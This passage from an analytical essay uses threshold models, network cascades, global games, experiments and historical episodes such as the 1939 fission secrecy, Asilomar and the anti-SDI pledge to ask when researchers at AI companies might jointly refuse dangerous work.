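In another arrangement of four friendships, Ana, Ben and Carla all talk to each other and Dev talks only to Carla. Ana, Ben and Carla know that all three are willing, and each knows that the others know it, so they refuse together. Dev has heard only from Carla, so he keeps working until he learns more.

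These friendships can make up for a missing instigator. In Granovetter's riot, two people who are each waiting for one other person will wait forever. If they have told each other this, they can start together. Chwe found that the extreme sensitivity of cascades to a few early thresholds depends heavily on assuming that communication only goes one way. Chwe's later paper, *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000), separates participants into stages, from initial adopters to late adopters. A network helps by informing each stage about the earlier ones and by creating common knowledge within each stage.

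Even when instigators act first, it can be hard to tell whether they caused what followed. In political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's model of revolution, an active vanguard emerges only in societies where people already expect each other to take part. Vanguards and mass uprisings would then appear together even if the vanguards made no difference.

### When people are unsure what success requires

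Unlike Ana, Ben and Carla, researchers at a real company probably don't know exactly how many refusals it would take to stop a project. Economists study this kind of uncertainty with global games, coordination games in which each person gets a slightly different signal about the situation.

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, start with a simple version for a very large group. Applied to a refusal, *θ* is the share of researchers who must refuse for it to succeed, and *c* is the cost of refusing, between 0 and 1. The payoffs are:

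| | Share refusing is at least *θ* | Share refusing is below *θ* |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Keep working | 0 | 0 |

If everyone knows *θ* and it is between 0 and 1, there are two stable outcomes. Either everybody refuses or nobody does, and the payoffs don't determine which.

Now suppose each researcher has only a private impression of *θ*, perhaps from seeing how hard it would be to replace her own team, and these impressions are scattered around the true value. Suppose also that priors are diffuse, meaning that beforehand the researchers had no reason to think one value of *θ* more likely than another. Researchers with lower impressions are more optimistic, so each refuses if her impression is below some cutoff.

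A researcher whose impression is exactly at the cutoff has no idea how it ranks among her colleagues' impressions. To her, the share of colleagues who are more optimistic, and will therefore refuse, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin call such beliefs about what others will do "diffuse".

Let *θ*\* be the highest value of *θ* at which the refusal succeeds. At that value, the share refusing is exactly *θ*\*, just enough. At lower values of *θ*, people's impressions are lower too, so more of them refuse. The refusal therefore succeeds whenever the share refusing is at least *θ*\*, and the researcher at the cutoff puts the chance of this at 1 − *θ*\*. Because she is at the cutoff, refusing and working must be equally attractive to her, which happens when the chance of success equals *c*. So:

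1 − *θ*\* = *c*, which gives *θ*\* = 1 − *c*

If *c* = 0.8, a researcher who refuses gains 0.2 if the refusal succeeds and loses 0.8 if it fails. The refusal succeeds only if 20 percent of the researchers or fewer would be enough to stop the project. If *c* = 0.3, she gains 0.7 or loses 0.3, and the refusal succeeds whenever 70 percent or fewer would be enough.

Suppose that at least half of them must actually refuse to succeed, and that their impressions of that share have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the truth. More than 99 percent refuse when the cost is 0.3. When it is 0.8, fewer than one in 10,000 do, although everyone would be better off if all of them refused. Lowering the cost makes each person more willing to refuse and also makes her expect more of the others to refuse. The outcome also depends on people's impressions, so anyone with a stake in it has a reason to manipulate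 those impressions.

This version assumes that success benefits only those who join. That might be roughly true of a strike that wins better terms for the strikers, but if a refusal prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits. Suppose success is worth 1 to every researcher, whether or not she refused. In a very large group, her own choice almost never decides the outcome, so refusing leaves her worse off by *c* whatever the others do. The assurance game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody refuses.

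Between these two cases, part of the benefit might go only to people who join, such as their colleagues' respect or a clear conscience about having helped. If *b* is that part, the limit becomes *θ*\* = 1 − *c*/*b*. With *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, the refusal succeeds only if 40 percent or fewer would be enough, compared with 70 percent before. With *c* = 0.8, nobody refuses, because *c* is greater than *b*, the most that joiners could gain for themselves.

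People may refuse because they care about others. *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles* (Gieczewski and Kocak, 2023) models partly altruistic citizens who protest because they might change the outcome, even if protesting brings them no private benefit. A small chance of making the difference can be worth a large sacrifice when many people would benefit. The citizens' willingness to protest also depends on what they expect to happen later, so a change in those expectations may be enough to trigger a revolt.

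A failed attempt makes the next one harder. When Angeletos and colleagues let people try repeatedly, everyone learns from each failure that *θ* is higher than the optimists had hoped. After a big failed attempt, nobody tries again until people have learned a lot more or the other side has become weaker. In the cascade models with random joining, by contrast, repeated walkouts only help, because nobody draws conclusions from failed ones.

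### Close teams and distant friends

Most people learn about a refusal from particular colleagues and friends, so it matters who is connected to whom. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts simulated people with randomly chosen contacts. Each person acts once a certain share of their contacts have acted. If that share is 18 percent, one contact is enough to persuade someone who has five contacts or fewer, but someone with ten contacts needs two.

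A cascade from one instigator has to spread first through people whom a single contact can persuade. Let *z* be the average number of contacts, *pₖ* the share of people who have *k* contacts, and *ρₖ* the chance that one contact is enough to persuade such a person. Large cascades are possible when:

∑ *k*(*k* − 1)*ρₖpₖ* > *z*

Dividing the left side by *z* gives the average growth from one step of the cascade to the next. With a threshold of 18 percent and an average of three contacts, each step is about 1.9 times as large as the last. With an average of eight contacts, each step is a third as large, and the cascade soon dies out.

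In Watts's simulations at this threshold, large cascades happened when people had between about one and six contacts on average. With fewer contacts, the network was too fragmented for a cascade to spread, and with more, most people had too many inactive contacts for one active contact to activate them. Near the upper limit, only one of 1,000 attempts set off a large cascade, but that one reached the whole network, even though it started no differently from the others. A long series of resignations that nobody follows is therefore weak evidence that nobody will follow the next one.

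The early part of Watts's cascades depends on people who will act after a single contact does. Damon Centola and Michael Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that people often want confirmation from several others, not repeated confirmation from one, before doing something demanding, risky or controversial. They call such behaviour a complex contagion, whereas a cold or a piece of news is a simple contagion that can spread through a single contact. Acting may become easier or more worthwhile as others join. Having several participants also makes a claim more credible and an action more legitimate, and emotions can build up in a group.

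Centola and Macy illustrate the difference with people arranged in a ring, where each knows the two nearest people on either side. One friendship across the ring is enough to carry news to the far side, but an action that people take only after two of their contacts have acted needs three. Two of these friendships lead to the same person on the far side, who then acts. The third leads to that person's neighbour, who now also has two contacts who have acted. The action can then spread locally. If people require *a* such contacts, the number of friendships needed is *a*(*a* + 1)/2, or six when *a* is three.

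Suppose a close team of six researchers at one AI company refuses a project. Each has one friend at a rival company, and the six friends work in different teams. If each friend needs to see two contacts refuse before joining, none will join, since each knows only one. But suppose the six researchers' friends were instead three people in a single team, each friends with two of the six. All three could join, and their teammates would then know three people who were refusing. News of the refusal would reach the rival company in both cases.

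Companies can be strongly connected. *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that groups of people with many overlapping friendships can be far apart, and that social media helps them stay connected. A group of researchers who moved to another company together and kept in touch with their old team could provide this kind of link.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges the advice to rely on close groups. If people sometimes act before their thresholds are met, friendships between distant groups speed up a cascade, because one friend is occasionally enough to start it in a new group. This seems more relevant to brief walkouts than to resignations. When joining is hard to reverse, a few scattered friendships between companies are more likely to stop a cascade.

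Close groups can also be too small or too alike. Chwe found that close friendships work better when thresholds are low, and scattered ones when thresholds are high. In his model, people use their friendships to learn who is willing to act anywhere in the group, and scattered friendships help them find out about more people. In Centola and Macy's model, by contrast, scattered friendships are a bigger handicap when thresholds are high, because people need several of their own contacts to act first. Other studies that Centola (2013) discusses found that moderate similarity among contacts helps collective action, while too much can impede it by making people's networks less diverse.

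The same ties affect whether a refusal lasts. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024) show that how large a lasting refusal can be depends on the network's *k*-core, the largest group in which everyone has at least *k* contacts inside the group. Suppose each researcher will keep refusing only while at least three of her contacts do, and five teammates who all know each other are refusing without outside support. If one goes back to work, the other four can continue because each still has three refusing contacts. If a second goes back, the remaining three have only two each, so they give up too.

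## Do tipping points appear when tested on people?

Tipping points appear in laboratory groups, roughly where the models predict them. Field experiments with protesters and campaigners are less encouraging, because people who learned that more of their peers would take part often did less. None of these experiments involved a risk to participants' careers.

### Agreeing on a name

Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online for *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, both members of a randomly matched pair saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how big the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

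The experimenters then introduced a "committed minority" of confederates, who kept using a different name whatever their partners did. In five groups this minority made up at most 21 percent of the group, and by the end only 6 percent of the other participants, on average, were using its name. In the other five it made up 25 to 31 percent, and adoption of its name reached between 72 and 100 percent.

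A simple model explains why a quarter can be enough. Each person remembers about a dozen recent partners and picks the name that most of them used. Suppose 15 percent of partners always use the new name and everyone else uses the old one. The chance that more than half of a person's last 12 partners used the new name is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 percent, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches raises this chance for everyone else, and the committed minority never switches back. Once the minority is large enough, people therefore adopt the new name faster than they return to the old one.

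Earlier estimates of the tipping point ranged from 10 to 40 percent. The experiment counts against the lowest of these, but Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 percent to be universal. Under their model, the tipping point in an experiment this short could be anywhere from 20 to 30 percent. In one pair of groups, the one with a single extra confederate succeeded and the other failed, but the groups were made up of different people, so luck may also have played a part.

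At a company with 1,000 researchers, a quarter would be 250 people who refuse from the first day and never give in. The confederates spread the new name by meeting people repeatedly, so these researchers would also have to stay in contact with their colleagues rather than resign.

The experiment also left out much of what makes refusal hard. Neither name was better than the other, and no employer was defending the old one. Participants lost nothing by using the new name once most others had switched, whereas strikers lose pay even if everyone joins.

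### Giving up a costly habit

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, penalised the first people to abandon a norm. They divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every round, each student chose blue or green and was matched with a random partner. At first, blue paid everyone more. Green later paid more for a growing number of students and eventually for all of them, as they knew it would. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was largest for someone whose colour few others were using. Every group started out on blue, so students had to risk this penalty to move their group to green.

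Let *b* be the extra reward for green, *p* the largest possible penalty, and *f* the share of the group choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the number of people using the other colour, someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *f* and then pays *p*(1 − *f*). The expected penalty is *p*(1 − *f*)², compared with *pf*² for someone who chooses blue. The difference is *p*(1 − 2*f*), and green is the better choice once *b* exceeds it. The tipping point is therefore:

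*f* = 1/2 − *b*/(2*p*)

Some people move earlier because they expect to speed up the change. Someone who expects to bring it forward by *γ* rounds behaves as if the reward *b* were (1 + *γ*)*b*. To go first, a person must expect to bring the change forward by more than six rounds when the tipping point is 43 percent, but one and a half rounds is enough when it is 30 percent.

Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would switch to green if the tipping point was below about 35 percent and would otherwise stay on blue. They were right about 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows below. In the remaining rows, they kept the tipping point at 43 percent and tried other ways to get the groups to switch.

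| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on preferences in earlier groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for the earliest users of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
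| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The poll took place in round 14, when most students were likely to prefer green. It worked even though the students already had a good idea of how many others preferred green. Andreoni and colleagues think the poll coordinated the students' expectations, much as a meeting would have for Ana, Ben and Carla.

Instant feedback discouraged students from trying to switch, probably because they could see that almost nobody was following. A public running count of refusals might also discourage people from refusing in the first few days.

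When students set the penalties, they set them so high that their groups could not leave blue, and those who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to raise them. The prize produced instigators in every group, but only half of the groups tipped. It gave no incentive to the slightly more cautious people whom the instigators needed to join them next. Even when the change succeeded, most instigators earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed on blue. Instigators tended to be comfortable with risk and to dislike conforming.

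The experiment had six groups per condition. That is enough to distinguish five successes from none, but not five from three, so the ranking of the poll above the prize is tentative.

### When news of a crowd keeps people at home

In both laboratory games, people had to join the new convention to benefit from it. In a protest they can free-ride.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied students at a Hong Kong university before the annual pro-democracy march of July 1, 2016. A week beforehand, 17 percent of the students in the study planned to march, and each student guessed that percentage. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of them the true figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked 1,234 students whether they had gone.

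| | Learned the true figure | Did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Had guessed too low | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) |
| Had guessed too high | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) |

Students who learned that more classmates planned to march than they had thought were less likely to go, while those who learned that fewer did were more likely to. Only 37 students in the study marched, so these percentages would have changed a lot if a handful had decided differently, and the drop among students who had guessed too low is only weakly significant. Still, both results suggest that students were less likely to march when they expected more of their classmates to.

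Cantoni and colleagues estimate that when a student's forecast of turnout rose by one percentage point, the student's own chance of marching fell by about half a point. A cascade needs the opposite effect, with higher expected turnout bringing more people in. The researchers warn against taking the number too literally, but if it is even roughly right, a rumour of a big crowd would reduce turnout.

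Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons. Some students may have been free-riding. Students also thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a crackdown. And some may march to show their commitment, which is easier to do in a small march. The researchers expect people to encourage each other more in a one-off protest that will either topple a dictator or end the movement. By that logic, news of high participation might help a mass resignation but hurt a weekly walkout.

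Campaigners in a democracy, with no crackdown to fear, reacted in a similar way. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, surveyed 1,411 supporters of a Western European party before a national election. A random half learned that 37 percent of party members planned to canvass door to door. The median guess had been 10 percent. Those told the true figure planned about three days of canvassing, compared with four for the others, and the party's smartphone app recorded 38 percent fewer doors visited per person. The estimate for doors is imprecise, and its margin of error just includes no effect. The party's organisers had assumed that hearing about others' plans would encourage people to canvass, and had been sending emails announcing that everybody was going door to door.

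The drop came from supporters with weak ties to the party, such as those who weren't members or had never canvassed. Supporters with strong ties showed no consistent change. In a follow-up survey, free-riding was a common reason for doing less, while people who said they would do more mostly mentioned enjoyment or identifying with the group.

Free-riding can't be purely a matter of calculation, though, because people should then do more once they learn that their effort counts for more. *Political activists are not driven by instrumental motives* describes an experiment in which some of 1,184 party activists received evidence that canvassing mobilises voters. The evidence made no difference to how much they canvassed. In a second experiment, with 1,885 activists, news that canvassing had helped party leaders' careers made no difference either. Some of the supporters in the earlier study may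 simply have felt that others were already doing enough.

Some field studies find that protest spreads. Cantoni and colleagues cite research by González on Chilean students, who protested more when their peers did. But peers also pass on reasons to protest, along with the time and place, so the study can't isolate the effect of how many peers protested.

Taking part once can also make people more likely to do it again. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. The students who went because of it were more likely to protest a year later, although their political beliefs hadn't changed. An organiser might therefore benefit from a small, easy refusal even if it achieves nothing at the time.

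### Learning what others think

The Hong Kong students and the party supporters learned what other people planned to do. In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott instead told men what other men thought (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020).

Researchers asked 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each session brought together 30 men from the same area, who on average knew about half of the others present. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who hadn't been told the number, 23 percent chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had.

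Three to five months later, about 16 percent of men in the informed group reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent in the other group. About 6 percent reported that their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent. More wives in the informed group had also found work, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance.

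In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either at home or outside it for 20 percent more pay. Some of them first heard that 82 percent of young married men approved of women working outside the home. Hearing this raised the share choosing the outside job from 18 to 33 percent.

These men had been hiding their opinions from each other, mostly by never raising the subject. In another survey, men who often discussed it with friends and relatives knew fairly accurately what others thought. AI researchers who already discuss risk often with each other may therefore have less to learn from a staff poll than people at a company where the subject is taboo.

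A poll would also have to ask the right question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely confirms the Saudi finding among male and female students at a university in Riyadh, but reports very different patterns for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. Similarly, researchers might underestimate how many colleagues worry about AI but be right that few of them want to stop work.

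The experiments differ in who benefits as well as in the kind of news people received, so they don't show that organisers should publicise opinions and keep quiet about turnout. A Saudi family keeps the wife's wages, and a student in the colour game keeps the reward for green, but everyone shares in a political victory. None of the experiments varied the kind of news while holding the type of benefit fixed. The benefits of refusing to build dangerous AI would also be shared, so the Hong Kong result may be the better guide to researchers who are tempted to free-ride, while the Saudi result is more relevant to those who mainly fear their colleagues' disapproval.

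### The 3.5 percent figure

Activists often quote 3.5 percent, a much smaller number than 25 percent. Erica Chenoweth of Harvard found that authoritarian governments almost always gave way to campaigns that brought out that share of the country's population at a peak event, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). The number describes how large winning campaigns were, not a tipping point, and a campaign could reach 3.5 percent without reaching a tipping point, or the reverse.

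Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a tendency and notes that Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part. Most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Momentum, organisation and leadership probably matter as much as size, and movements often need them to get that big.

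The magazine Convergence objects that the 3.5 percent rule confuses correlation with causation. In Chenoweth's data, the First Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, counts as a failure with 3.45 percent of the population participating. Taken literally, the rule implies that the uprising would have won in 1990 with 152,000 participants instead of 150,000.

The 3.5 percent figure makes even less sense in a workplace. Chenoweth derived it from campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial self-determination, and a Commons Library guide for activists repeats Chenoweth's warning that it may not apply to other kinds of reform. A huge crowd can paralyse a capital and make soldiers and officials reconsider which side to support. At a company with 1,000 researchers, 3.5 percent is only 35 people, and the effect of their absence depends on whether the remaining 965 can do their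 work.

### What cascade models leave out

Chenoweth's emphasis on organisation matches an earlier criticism of cascade theories. These theories became a popular explanation of the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. In *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, Tom Slee (2012) argues that people who use network models assume from the start that what matters is information passing between individuals. Organisations, trust, symbols and shared identity are hard to put into such a model, so modellers leave them out.

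The canvassing experiment supports Slee on identity, because the news discouraged mainly the loosely attached supporters. A threshold therefore depends on what people feel they belong to as well as on how many others are acting. The threshold model leaves out organisation and shared history, but the students in the colour game had neither, so the model's success there doesn't count against Slee.

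Slee also objects that preference falsification is visible only after an uprising, because beforehand nobody can tell people who are hiding their opinions from contented citizens. The experiments contradict this, at least where researchers can run anonymous surveys. Bursztyn and colleagues measured the hidden majority in Riyadh before anything had changed. When Cantoni and colleagues asked the Hong Kong students directly, 22 percent supported violence in pursuit of political rights. The figure was about 39 percent when they used a method that kept researchers from knowing who held the opinion. The two methods gave similar answers on support for independence, so students weren't hiding everything. Slee still has a point that private opinions may not predict action. Far more than 3 percent of those students opposed the Chinese Communist Party, but only 3 percent marched.

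Slee's third objection is to the assumption that protesters are safer in larger crowds. Tiananmen Square, he points out, did not become safer as more people gathered. The Hong Kong students agreed that large protests were more likely to lead to a crackdown. This undermines Kuran's and Lohmann's explanations of why people join, but it doesn't contradict Granovetter's rule. Slee suggests that people may join large protests because large protests matter more, and people with that motive would still have thresholds.

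Employees who refuse work at an AI company probably become safer at first as more colleagues join them, but management may ignore three refusals and feel it has to respond to 300.

### When a career is at stake

The students in Andreoni's study earned about $36 each. A researcher at a frontier AI company could lose thousands of times as much by resigning, and tipping is less likely when people have more to lose by acting. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a threshold model in which the same intervention can start a cascade, do very little or cause a backlash, depending on how much people lose by acting and how much they care about what others do.

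In the colour game, groups reliably switched when the tipping point was below 35 percent, meaning the personal reward for change was more than 30 percent of the penalty for standing alone. As a rough guide, if refusing alone would cost a researcher $500,000, a clear conscience and her colleagues' respect would have to be worth more than $150,000 to her. This estimate is optimistic because the students' penalties disappeared once everyone had switched, whereas a researcher who resigns may never recover her lost pay.

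Fewer people also act than say they will. In Hong Kong, 17 percent of students planned to march and 3 percent did, although the bookseller due to lead the march pulled out that morning, fearing for his safety. Among the party supporters, 49 percent intended to canvass, and the app recorded 12 percent doing so. If 400 researchers said in a survey that they would refuse, between 70 and 100 would actually refuse at the same ratios. Resigning is much harder than marching for an afternoon, so the real number could be lower still. Researchers might be more likely to follow through if they promised their colleagues publicly instead of answering a survey.

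Other differences favour the researchers. Many have savings and could find another job quickly, and people who have worked closely together for years may be more like the party's committed supporters than its casual ones. Each researcher also has more influence over the outcome than one marcher in a crowd of 26,000.

A small trial inside a company would give better evidence than any of these comparisons, because it would measure actual refusals by the people in question, at a personal risk most of them could accept. Staff could run an anonymous poll on whether it is acceptable to turn down a particular project, share the result with half of the teams, and count how many people in each half then turned it down. Talk between teams would make the difference between the halves harder to interpret.

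## What happened when scientists refused?

Scientists have tried several times since 1939 to hold back work they thought was dangerous. They risked losing discoveries, funding and sometimes careers, so these attempts are better evidence of what people will give up than a laboratory game is. But there have been only a few, and each differed from the others in several ways at once.

### Keeping fission secret, 1939–40

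Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. As Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien.

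In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists to keep studying the question without publishing their findings. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" to the proposal.

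On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying fission. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In the letter Weart describes, Szilard was more tentative, suggesting that some steps might be needed and promising to cable if anyone agreed on them. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot's team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

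By then the Columbia group had found the same thing. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued with Fermi until he agreed to accept the majority's decision. The group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard's friends then quickly recruited others. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, joined too. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that a fission bomb was possible or that the secret could be kept.

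Szilard was an instigator, and Fermi's threshold was half his group. Joliot's threshold was higher than the level of support the organisers could show him. His team could hardly believe that everybody would stick to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. They also feared that a rival would publish first and cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A muddled press report had already convinced them that the Americans were leaking the result. In early April, Joliot cabled that he would publish.

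His decision ended the plan, because a secret lasts only if every laboratory that can discover it keeps quiet. If ten laboratories each have a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is 35 percent. Each laboratory also has more to gain from publishing when its rivals are silent, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Columbia released its papers, and on April 22 Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to the German education ministry and War Office. Both countries began official research programmes.

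Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He later persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. When Fermi's team found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, a senior colleague asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. Later that year, German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon wouldn't work, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

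In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit made secrecy general by asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who would show sensitive ones only to a few colleagues. The committee would eventually publish these papers with their original dates and acknowledge the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, the committee controlled everything that American journals published on fission. The scheme protected physicists from losing credit, which had been one of Joliot's fears. It also needed the agreement of only a few editors instead of every physicist. The government left the physicists to organise it themselves.

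Breit also had better timing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the scheme. But German troops were now overrunning France, so nobody can say how much of the scheme's success came from its design and how much from fear.

The secrecy was never meant to stop the research, and many of the same physicists went on to build the atomic bomb. It also made the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspicious. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin.

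### Rotblat leaves alone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

Security officers suspected Joseph Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. A colleague who was waiting for just one other person to refuse would not have known that someone had. The project continued without him, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

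Publicity might not have changed much. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat wrote that most of his colleagues had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of those who did have qualms, some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Only the last group was held back by a personal risk that refusing together could reduce.

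### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed such an experiment after a colleague objected.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the risks. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included several of the people best placed to do this work.

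That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 participants, most of them scientists. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged riskier. Some experiments would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits.

The pause lasted about seven months, and there is no well-known case of anyone breaking it. Joining delayed a laboratory's work but did it little other harm, since its rivals were waiting too. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small enough for people to know who was doing what, and some of them controlled materials that others needed. Stanley Cohen, for example, had developed a widely used plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries new genes into bacteria), and he asked laboratories that wanted it to promise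 not to use it for certain hazardous experiments.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research on recombinant DNA, turned the Asilomar precautions into guidelines for everyone it funded. Scientists who ignored them risked losing their grants. Even so, the rules became harder to follow once there was a valuable prize to win. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet approved. The feared disasters did not happen, and NIH relaxed its rules from 1978. Recombinant DNA became the basis of the biotechnology industry.

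### Did Asilomar protect the public or the scientists?

Critics argue that Asilomar protected scientists' autonomy as much as the public. The organisers mostly limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Most of those who set the precautions wanted to do the experiments. Lawyers at the meeting warned participants about legal liability, and many participants expected outsiders to impose rules if scientists didn't. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. When Congress considered laws on the research in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them.

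Defenders of the biologists can point out that the biologists raised the alarm before the public had heard of the problem, and that they delayed their own work. Later experience supported their decision to resume it. But that doesn't resolve Kennedy's objection, which was about who should decide while the danger was still uncertain.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, insisted on deciding for themselves, and the city passed its own rules for laboratories. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), the rules gave companies stability instead of driving them away, and the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because of the rules. If so, the scientists had less to fear from outside regulation than they thought.

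Biologists may also have kept to the moratorium because they wanted to avoid regulation. Anyone who broke it would have embarrassed the field and made strict laws more likely, so even colleagues who didn't care about the health risks had a reason to disapprove. Self-interest can therefore strengthen a refusal, but it also gives people a reason to end it once the threat of regulation has passed.

### Physicists against Star Wars, 1985–86

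In 1983, President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", offered universities a lot of money. In the summer of 1985, Physics Today reported that a postdoctoral researcher and a graduate student at Cornell, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, were circulating a petition against accepting the money. Physicists at the University of Illinois had a similar petition, and the two campaigns later merged. In the text preserved by the American Physical Society, signatories promised to "neither solicit nor accept SDI funds". They also hoped to deny the programme the prestige of their universities' names.

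By October, the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physicists at 12 of them had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986). Majorities in 59 physics departments had signed by then.

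Departments differed a good deal. The Princeton figures below come from NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, the Illinois figure from Physics Today, and the combined figure from The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*.

| Faculty | Share who signed |
|---|---|
| Princeton physics, 1985 | 75% |
| Illinois physics, 1985 | 73% |
| Princeton mathematics, 1985 | 60% |
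| 20 leading physics departments combined, 1986 | nearly 60% |
| Harvard physics, 1985 | 33% |

One would expect these differences if people were responding to their close colleagues, but physicists with similar views may also have gathered in the same departments.

The people who signed the petition were often not the people SDI needed. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts, especially those working on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. At Illinois, the petition made less headway among engineers. A theoretical physicist who had no use for SDI money gave up nothing by signing, but an engineer might have lost a laboratory's main source of funding. Charles describes in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* how one Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money for research on growing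 semiconductor crystals.

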